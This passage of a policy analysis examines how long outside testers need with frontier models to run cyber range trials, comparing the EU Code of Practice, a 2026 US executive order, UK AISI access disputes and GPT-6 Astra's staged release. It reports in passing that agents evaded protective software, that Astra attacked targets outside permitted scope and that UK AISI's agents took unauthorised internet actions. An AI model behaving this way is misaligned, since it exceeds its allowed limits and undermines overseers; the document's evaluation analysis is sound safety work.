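The threshold of the safeguard for rare successes may also be too low for ranges. The safeguard applies only when a model succeeds in less than 1% of its runs, so it played no part in the nine settings, where even the weakest model scored about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately. A model that completes a range in 5% of its runs succeeds often enough to matter but would not trigger the safeguard, so testers would need to raise the threshold.

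If the only question is whether a model can complete a range, the institute could stop at the first completion confirmed by reading the transcript. With a true success rate of 30% and a limit of ten runs, done one at a time, this takes an average of 3.2 runs. At 5%, it takes an average of eight. The institute would save the most runs on the most capable models, but it would learn much less about how reliable they are.

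optstop could still help a range trial by shortening the tests that compete with it for the developer's servers. Ten repeats of 78 CTF tasks, at up to 2.5 million tokens each, use almost 2 billion tokens. Saving a third of that would free about 650 million, enough for six full runs on The Last Ones.

### Forecasting long runs from short ones

Testers could also use short runs to predict the results of long ones. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, which UK AISI tested on a 32-step company attack and a seven-step industrial one. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, with no plateau in sight. A tester who knows the average number of steps at 10 and 30 million tokens can therefore extend the line to 100 million:

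steps at 100M = steps at 30M + 1.1 × (steps at 30M − steps at 10M)

The factor 1.1 is ln(100/30) divided by ln(30/10). If a model averages 10 steps at 10 million tokens and 14 at 30 million, the forecast for 100 million is about 18. The 10-million-token result can be read partway through each 30-million-token run, so ten runs provide both averages. They use 300 million tokens, instead of the billion that ten runs at 100 million would use.

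The forecast is much less certain than the averages behind it. Suppose the standard deviation is 7 steps, the minimum for Mythos Preview's April results, and each average comes from a separate set of ten runs. The forecast of 18 steps then has a 95% margin of error of about ten steps either way, giving a range of about 8 to 28. Taking both averages from the same runs reduces the margin because some of the errors cancel out.

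A more basic problem is that average progress doesn't show whether the agent can get past a particular obstacle. No model has completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so runs below that budget include no completions. Because newer models gain more from large budgets, a forecast that assumes a new model will gain only as much as older ones did would tend to underestimate it.

*Infrathon* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can optimise the software that runs AI systems, provides similar evidence from outside hacking. On six tasks, it compares one long run with two or four shorter runs that use the same total computing time. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems, while short runs remained competitive on the smallest components. In 135 of 150 runs, the best score was still improving in the second half. On whole systems, though, most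 of the improvement came earlier, and half of those runs had reached 90% of their final score by about 41% of the budget. A forecast from the first half might therefore be close to the final score, but on a range, the small remainder might include the step that completes the attack.

Token use may be easier to forecast than success. The method in *TokenCast* (2026) predicts how many tokens an agent will use while it works. In simulations with recorded runs, it matched the number of tasks finished under a fixed budget while using 21% fewer tokens. Testers could use such forecasts to plan server capacity. But the method learns from earlier runs and works better on a new model after a few examples from that model, so part of this work also has to wait until the model arrives.

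Forecasts are therefore better for planning a trial than for replacing it. Testers could use short runs to decide which range should get the most long runs, provided that the short runs don't delay the long ones.

### Ranges from outside the institute

An institute without suitable ranges could use somebody else's. Liu and colleagues' AgentCyberRange and Irregular's CyScenarioBench are two possibilities.

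| | The Last Ones | AgentCyberRange | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Not open | Free to download | Private |
| Contents | One 32-step attack | 8 ranges and 15 web applications | Scenarios based on real incidents |
| Defences | None | In some ranges | Monitoring that reacts to the attacker |

AgentCyberRange would save the most preparation. Liu and colleagues publish the ranges with software that sets them up, resets them between runs and checks whether an attack succeeded. Its web applications also test how an agent breaks in from outside, which The Last Ones does not test.

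On the internal networks, testers can give the agent only an entry point, an entry point and a map of the network, or specific hints about the weaknesses. GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of these tasks without help and 46.3% with more specific hints. By comparing results across these levels of help, testers can quickly find out whether an agent is failing at exploration or at the attacks themselves.

The defended ranges also revealed behaviour that an undefended range can't measure. Some agents attacked decoy machines or left warning signs for defenders, while others altered their attack code to get past protective software. GPT-5.5 scored well below the maximum, but its scores date from mid-2026 and its attempts were limited to a set number of steps, so newer models allowed more steps may do much better.

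AgentCyberRange's main disadvantage is that it is public. Its set-ups could end up in a model's training data, as solutions to public CTF tasks do. A high score would then be hard to interpret, and a short access window would leave testers little time to find out whether the model had memorised the answers.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* avoids this by keeping its scenarios private. Irregular studies real incidents and turns them into attack trees, diagrams that record what each step requires and what it makes possible. It then builds new networks around these trees, with monitoring tools and simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive. In some scenarios, the agent has to pick a password out of a recorded meeting. Irregular uses containers for its networks, whereas UK AISI uses virtual machines.

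Irregular describes its account as a working draft and lists several limitations. The simulated companies remain artificial, the tools for measuring how errors accumulate over a long attack are coarse, and the scenarios don't fully cover groups of agents that work together. Outsiders also can't inspect a private suite for mistakes. According to Irregular, some leading models have already undergone the tests. An institute that used the same scenarios as a developer could compare results directly, but its tests would be a less independent check.

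An institute could use the open ranges for rehearsal and keep private ones for the scored runs. For example, CAISI could use AgentCyberRange to find faults in its agent software before a new model arrives. UK AISI has already helped CAISI adopt its isolation software, so sharing a private range between the two should be easier than starting from scratch.

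## The EU Code of Practice: a recommended minimum of twenty business days

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recommends at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, for a thorough test. The recommendation is in the code's safety chapter, which applies to companies that sign it and whose models are capable enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. British and American institutes, by contrast, get whatever time a developer agrees to.

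### What the twenty days cover

Appendix 3.4 of the Code obliges the companies that signed it to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The right amount depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a period that "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues write in one passage that the Code "requires" 20 business days, which is stronger than the Code's wording. A company that allows less time can still argue that it was enough for the particular test.

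That argument would be hard to make for a range trial. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every Signatory has to assess, and range trials are among the longest tests of it.

The 20 days apply to the developer's own evaluation teams and, through Appendix 3.5, to independent outside evaluators. They are a period of work, not a pre-release window. Because the period includes designing the tests, a Signatory could count days that testers spent preparing before they had the model. If all 20 days follow first access, the window must be longer than 20 days to leave the developer any time to act on the findings. The appendix sets no minimum gap between the findings and the release.

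Other parts of Appendix 3.4 matter almost as much for a range trial. The European Commission lists computing budgets that allow long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower a score. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the model version with the fewest safeguards. Under Appendix 3.5, Signatories may not store or analyse data from external evaluators' test runs without permission, which helps keep the solution to a private range out of the next model's training data.

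The Code gives government institutes no priority as outside evaluators. An evaluator needs expertise, secure systems and an agreement to protect confidential information. UK AISI would presumably qualify, but a Signatory can choose a private company instead. Anthropic could therefore leave UK AISI out of pre-release testing, as it did with Mythos 5.1, without departing from the Code.

### The exceptions

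A Signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model released before the Code or one that has passed the full assessment, as long as there are no other reasons to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. Its scores on lightweight benchmarks must be no higher, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences that would make it more dangerous.

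The benchmark condition can miss large gains in hacking ability. Claude Opus 4.6 already solves nearly all of Cybench, so a far better model could score only a few points more. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin, which should rule out Cybench. But any lightweight benchmark is likely to consist of short tasks, which may not show that a new model can complete a range.

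A Signatory may also go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The Signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Quick automated tests during training don't have to meet the appendix's standards. For the full assessment before release, a Signatory doesn't have to repeat earlier work that still applies. It could reuse a range trial on an early checkpoint, for instance, but only if the result holds for the final model. Whether it holds can be uncertain, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview showed.

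### The same number in AEF-1

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to miclchen, it describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems". "Necessary" is stronger than the Code's "appropriate", but the guidance covers fewer cases, so one week of access to a minor update would not conflict with that guidance.

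Following AEF-1 doesn't guarantee four weeks. SecureBio lists the standard among its practices, but its assessment of GPT-5.5 took eight days. The agreement between AEF-1 and the Code is weak evidence that 20 business days is the right figure, since it may have been copied from one to the other, and the Code's appendix includes no calculation to support it.

### Legal force and the Commission's new powers

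The Code is a voluntary framework under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. Signatories use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, but full adherence is not conclusive evidence. They also have to submit a report on each model before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, this report should document external evaluations, so EU officials may learn about testing that is never made public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter may indicate which norms will shape expectations outside Europe too.

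The European Commission can also test models itself under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission requests access to a model, it sets the deadline and the conditions. It can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer doesn't see the test.

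The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed these access rights in the draft because testing through an ordinary API can miss some risks. Speed matters more to a range trial than access to the weights. The regulation lets the Commission specify the minimum throughput for an evaluation, so it could require the token rate that a range trial needs in its decision, whereas UK AISI has to ask for it.

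The deadline in such a decision is the date by which the developer must provide access. The regulation sets no minimum length for a test, doesn't make the 20 business days legally binding and doesn't oblige the Commission to test every model before release. The Commission would also need a range, or an expert who has one. It can keep a standing list of independent experts, which would save time, but it has to consider any contracts they had with developers in the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced testers may have had such contracts.

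In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It must find that the developer appears to have infringed the AI Act and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. A test shorter than the recommended 20 business days would probably not be enough on its own, because the code is voluntary. Fines come too late to affect a release, since the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

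### The case for longer windows

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious weaknesses. They rely on existing tools and public benchmarks because they have no time to design new tests, build agent software for the model or repeat failed runs. Longer access would let them do all of this and take more samples. That should reduce false negatives, where a dangerous ability goes unnoticed, as well as false positives, because testers can check a surprising success before they report it. Developers also have an interest in avoiding false positives, since an overstated risk could delay a release unnecessarily.

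*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, gives a hypothetical example of launch pressure. A developer plans ten trials, infrastructure problems spoil three, and everyone else at the company is ready to launch. The team reports five trials instead of running all ten again. If a model completes a range 30% of the time, the chance of seeing no successes is about 3% with ten runs and 17% with five.

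The argument for more time is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared test results for the same model after one week and after four. Charnock and colleagues rely mostly on reasoning and on testers' own accounts of short evaluations. They also assume that staff numbers stay the same, so more days mean more expert hours. An institute that moves half its team to the next model after a week would gain much less from the extra time.

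Their proposal isn't entirely consistent about what 20 days can achieve. The lowest of its three access levels includes at least 20 business days, yet they describe testers at this level as having too little time to design their own tests or repeat runs. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect 20 days to allow both.

### What longer access costs

A four-week test takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the release. The people who know how to support outside testers may also be preparing the launch. The model may change so much during the test that the results no longer apply to the released version.

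Longer access also leaves more time for secrets to leak. A tester with access to a model without safeguards could misuse it for a cyberattack, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally pass knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures such as accounts that expire automatically, access logs and confidentiality agreements. Setting these up takes staff time too, though much of that work is the same for a week of access as for a month.

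They suggest that developers who can't offer more time could partly make up for it with deeper access or more information. For example, testers who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer samples for a precise result. Those probabilities are much less useful on a range, where success depends on hundreds of commands and on how the network responds to each. Internal test results would help more, because an institute could use them to choose which range to start with. However, testers also need time to read the information, which limits how much it can help in a short window.

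The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants them to be fit for purpose. That is a reasonable objection to giving every model four weeks, but it is weaker for a model that might complete a new range, because testing that requires long runs.

### A range trial in twenty business days

The time formula shows what an institute could do with the full period. Suppose access starts on a Monday, the institute has five copies of The Last Ones ready, each run takes 12 hours, set-up takes two days, and staff need three working days to review 20 transcripts.

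| Working days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Connect the model; check the range and its isolation |
| 3–5 | Elicitation, with five runs on Wednesday night and five on Thursday night |
| 5–9 | 60 scored runs, from Friday evening to the following Thursday evening |
| 6–14 | Review of the 60 transcripts |
| 15–17 | Ten runs on the release candidate over the weekend, then review |
| 17–20 | Final report and reserve |

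The 60 scored runs take 12 rounds, or six days, two of which fall on a weekend. Reviewing the transcripts takes nine working days, but staff can start on the Monday, when 25 transcripts will be ready. The copies of the range are free for eight days after the runs finish, leaving time to repeat any run that a crash or a refusal spoiled.

In a single working week, the same team could complete about 15 scored runs. Set-up would take Monday and Tuesday, three rounds would finish by Thursday morning, and the review would last until around midday on Friday. The team would have no time for elicitation and none in reserve for a new checkpoint. With twenty copies, it could do at most 20 runs, because nobody would have time to read more transcripts.

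| | One week | Twenty business days |
|---|---|---|
| Scored runs | 15 | 60 |
| Chance of missing a 5% success rate entirely | 46% | 5% |
| 95% interval if a third of the runs succeed | 15% to 58% | 23% to 46% |
| Nights of elicitation | None | Two |
| Check on the release candidate | None | Ten runs |

The four-week plan uses up to 8 billion tokens, and its 60 scored runs need about 11,600 tokens a second. At the slow rate of 2,300, the scored runs alone would take 30 days. The Code's provision on computing budgets therefore matters as much to this plan as the number of days.

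A longer range would take up much of the period. Each run of the 200-hour intrusion takes two and a half to five days, so 20 runs on five copies take 10 to 20 days. If the runs start on the first Tuesday evening and take the full 20 days, they finish on the Monday of the fourth week. Staff then have four days to complete the review and the report, although each transcript could be five to ten times as long as one from The Last Ones.

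### Whether developers have met the period

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any company had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access. METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest. METR first received the model 20 business days before its release but spent only about 15 on the evaluation, so it reached 20 days only if access time is counted rather than evaluation time. Microsoft's testers also spent several weeks on GPT-5, but miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent evaluator.

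All the 2026 windows in miclchen's collection, which ends in April, fall well short of 20 business days, and the longest stated length is eight days. The window for Claude Mythos Preview may have been longer, because UK AISI's access could have begun up to six weeks before the announcement, but nobody has published the start date.

These figures don't prove that anyone broke the Code. The developers' own teams may have had 20 days, other outside evaluators may have had more time than those with published dates, and the Code allows shorter periods where appropriate.

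## The US order of June 2026: up to thirty days, and who tests first

The US government gets early access to models through voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI. An executive order of June 2026 added another voluntary route, with a maximum of 30 days. The US has no counterpart to the EU's recommended minimum of 20 business days.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release and keep assessing them afterwards. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also continue, on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST also says that experts from other agencies can take part and that the agreements support testing in classified environments, while Nextgov's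 *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test the models there. NIST's announcement gives no minimum length of access.

A classified setting could slow a range trial. CAISI would need copies of the range on a closed network, and the model would have to run on that network or be reachable from it. Staff can build the range in advance, but connecting a new model might take longer than the two days assumed in the earlier examples.

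### What the order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown weaknesses in widely used software, had made the first two aims more urgent.

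*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

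The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a licensing requirement. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that the government has no veto and that developers still control when they release a model.

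The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role through the Secretary of Commerce, whom the White House added after an earlier draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not limit what a developer can give CAISI under a separate agreement, so CAISI could in principle start testing before the 30 days begin.

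Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it includes range trials. If it consists of short tasks, it could miss a model whose main strength is completing long intrusions. The developer would then have no reason under the framework to offer the government up to 30 days of pre-release access.

### A maximum, counted back from partner release

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offers only three days stays within it, and the order does nothing to lengthen short tests. In working days, this maximum is about as long as the European minimum. The US limit would have made little difference to past tests. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.6 for a week, and among the government windows covered so far, only the one for Mythos Preview could have been longer than 30 days, since its upper limit is 42.

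The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes his adviser David Sacks, who called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

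Sacks has a point that 90 days is a long time. Ninety days before the release of Opus 4.6 was 7 November 2025, more than two weeks before Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5. But the draft's 90 days were also a maximum, so no developer would have had to wait that long.

The choice between 14 and 30 days matters more for range trials. Twenty 12-hour runs on five copies of The Last Ones take about a week, including set-up and review, so they fit into either period. The same number of runs on the 200-hour intrusion would take 15 to 25 days, so they would fit only into the 30-day period.

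It is also unclear when the 30 days start. The NSA needs some evidence of what a model can do before deciding whether it is covered, and the most direct way to get that evidence is to run the benchmark. The order sets no time for this initial testing and doesn't specify whether it counts towards the 30 days. If it takes a week and counts, 23 days remain for more thorough testing.

The end point is clearer. The order counts back from the release to trusted partners, as TechTarget correctly reports, not from publication, as Breaking Defense describes. If the government gets a model on 1 March, trusted partners get it on 31 March and the public gets it on 30 April, the order's window lasts 30 days, but general release comes 60 days after the government gets the model. The order neither reserves time for testing in April nor prevents it. Findings from April could still improve the safeguards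 before the public has the model, but too late to affect what the partners received.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not disclose the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released the text.

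TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the reviews will apply only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this to people familiar with a White House meeting with AI companies. If these sources are right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, for which a finding after release is least useful.

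Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked for the complete text on 7 August. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) used the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government records. The group then sued two White House offices, the Treasury and a bureau of the Commerce Department, as set out in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The group wants the terms of participation, the participants' names and the rules on access to models, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, and it asked the court to stop the agencies from withholding unclassified records.

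The two sides reached an agreement in September. By early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* had reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was declining to produce key documents. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the framework guarantees a minimum period or what part CAISI plays in it.

CAISI's own findings may also have become harder to obtain. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the center to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The report is brief and needs confirmation.

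The White House has been more open about a separate voluntary accord with six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the commitments CNA lists gives a government institute time with a model before its release.

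### The request to test in the United States first

In June 2026, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them.

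The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Politico's sources were anonymous, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* notes. The official reason, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

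The reason makes sense for a model that can find unknown weaknesses in American networks. Tests abroad can also go wrong, as UK AISI's did in July 2026. But American developers have had similar accidents in their own tests, so keeping a model in the United States doesn't remove that danger.

The companies have said little about their position. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's story, says they had to choose between refusing one of the best-resourced government testers in the world and risking annoying the White House. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, limiting the model to a set of US organisations. Its announcement said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including some abroad, as soon as possible. OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

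UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute still received some of the most capable models before release and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the evidence doesn't show that it lost all early access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. However, he relies on Politico's report, and neither company had answered his questions. The Indian Express points out that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

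The dispute was short. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that American developers could again give the British government early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had worked with Washington and the developers to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

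Argon was the only model he named, and Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so this example alone doesn't prove that the request had ended. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

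None of these reports says whether UK AISI now gets a model on the same day as the American testers. UK AISI could have access "before release" and still start testing weeks after them.

### Testing in turn or at the same time

Suppose CAISI and UK AISI each plan 20 twelve-hour runs on five copies of a range. An institute that gets the model on a Thursday can set up on Thursday and Friday, run the agents from Friday evening to Sunday evening, and review the transcripts from Monday to Wednesday. Each trial takes one week. The table shows how many working days the developer has between the last findings and the release.

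| Order of testing | Two-week window | Four-week window |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 5 | 15 |
| CAISI, then UK AISI | 0 | 10 |
| CAISI, two weeks of security fixes, then UK AISI | UK trial doesn't fit | 0 |

The last row follows most closely from the White House's reason, because securing US systems takes time after the American test has ended. Two weeks is a guess at how long that takes. Narayan said that the British government's monitoring service had cut the time to fix weaknesses in public systems from 50 days to eight. If securing US systems took eight days, UK AISI would still start too late to finish within a two-week window, and if it took 50, UK AISI would start long after a four-week window had closed.

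Testing at the same time puts more load on the developer's servers. At 100 million tokens per run, one trial needs about 11,600 tokens a second over the weekend, and two need about 23,100. If the servers can supply only the lower rate, the runs take four days instead of two. Both reviews then end on Friday of the second week, still three working days earlier than if the institutes had tested in turn.

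At the slow rate of 2,300 tokens a second, the runs for both trials take 20 days, whichever schedule the institutes choose. With set-up and review included, and assuming that staff work weekends, simultaneous trials would take 25 days and consecutive trials 30, the maximum the order allows.

Going second has some advantages. UK AISI could avoid configuration errors that CAISI had already found, and it might receive a checkpoint closer to the released version. It could also concentrate on a range that the model had failed in the first trial, but only if CAISI was allowed to share the result, which isn't certain when testing is classified.

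Institutes that test at the same time can get some of these benefits by exchanging notes every day. The British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in 2024, and AISI has published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If they used the same range and agent software, they could also combine their results. For a model that succeeds in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no successes is 36% with 20 runs and 13% with 40. Alternatively, each could use a different range, which would cover more kinds of attack in the same week.

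### Objections and a proposal for outside assessors

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that the order is less voluntary than it looks, because a developer that refuses to hand over its model still can't stop the NSA from labeling it a "covered frontier model" using a test the developer can neither see nor contest. The order does let the government share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so some may learn how their models scored.

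It is also unclear how freely companies can decline the rest. TechTarget notes that this may be hard for companies that have or want federal contracts. In June 2026, before the framework was finished, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first request of its kind before a release. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI had some reason to take the request seriously, because Anthropic had recently withdrawn its latest models after an export control order.

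The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that both companies now need government approval for their lists of early partners. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official who disputed this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Outsiders can't tell which account is correct without the framework's text. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* argues that secrecy is especially risky here because the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and could use its power to favour some over others.

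The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) criticises letting the NSA both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, because no outside expert can then catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision.

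The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A hospital or power company can't now tell what it would need to do to qualify. Clear criteria could save time before a release, since developers and officials could agree on most partners before the model was ready.

The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor adds time and expense, but considers both manageable. Whether the time is manageable depends on when the assessor does the work. If it checks the benchmark on released models before a new model arrives, it uses none of the 30 days. But if it has to confirm each new result, a week of checking would use almost a quarter of the 30-day maximum, and all of a window like the one CAISI had for Opus 4.6.

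## GPT-6 Astra: testing during a staged release

A developer that releases a model in stages can give outside testers more time without delaying the first stage. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because the company announced its concerns about the model's hacking ability almost four weeks before release, then held back the strongest hacking functions.

### From the warning to the release

On Friday 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only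 a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that Astra may be Critical |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused for safety reasons |
| 1 September | OpenAI places Astra at the Critical level |
| 3 September | The release begins; OpenAI publishes outside testers' findings |
| 28 September | UK AISI publishes its own post on Astra |

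In the August announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "will work with" government agencies and safety organisations to test what the model could do. This wording doesn't rule out earlier access for some testers, but if none had started by then, they had at most 27 days before the release. From Monday 10 August to the eve of the release, that left 18 working days, or 17 in England because of a bank holiday, slightly fewer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

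OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had only three days to test a near-final version, with fast access to a checkpoint and its written reasoning for two of them. UK AISI described its testing time as limited and couldn't finish its tests of how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent. OpenAI's summaries of UK AISI's work give no start date.

UK AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope of simulated hacking tests. OpenAI must have had this finding by 3 September, because it appears in the system card. AISI lists its own post under 28 September, but that date is little guide to how much warning OpenAI had, which might have been more than two weeks or only a day. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared, so its post may also include later work.

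### Which hacking tests outsiders ran

In UK AISI's simulated hacking test, other language models generated the result of every command. Astra had no real machines to attack, so this wasn't a range trial. The simulation let UK AISI do 499 runs with one version of the instructions and 500 with another, without copying or resetting a range. But an attack may work in the simulation when it would have failed on a real machine, so the test is much better evidence of what Astra would try than of what it could achieve.

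UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October, includes posts about range tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but none about Astra. The institute's director has said that it tested Astra, so it may have run a range trial without publishing the results. However, UK AISI's comments in the system card refer to monitoring that it "intends to use" in cyber evaluations, which suggests that at least some of those evaluations had not yet been done.

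The security of the institute's tests may have been one reason. Its agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in July, and on 1 October it published an update on what it had changed in its test environment and what remained to be done. A range trial with a model that might be Critical would have been hard to justify before the most important changes were in place.

Irregular is the only outside tester that the system card names for hacking ability. It used three sets of challenges, all without access to the public internet. CyScenarioBench, its private collection of long attacks, was the closest to a range trial. Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved six, with an average of 27%.

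OpenAI does not report how many runs this test included. If Irregular attempted each of the ten challenges equally often, it made at least seven attempts at each, or 70 in total, because fewer could not produce an average that rounds to 59%. Seven attempts would still give only a rough success rate for any one challenge.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the largest improvement on FrontierCyber, which uses real systems. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra didn't succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. In a third set of shorter tasks, it succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time in tasks about evading detection. An undefended range like The Last Ones may therefore be too easy to show much about Astra, and a range with the active defences UK AISI is adding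 would be more informative.

### What OpenAI's own tests add

OpenAI lists six sets of automated hacking tests for Astra, none of which involves an intrusion across several machines. It dropped its internal capture-the-flag tasks because they had become too easy. Its experts also gave the model two long assignments, to break into a widely used browser and to take control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. The experts supervised the model for safety but weren't allowed to contribute ideas.

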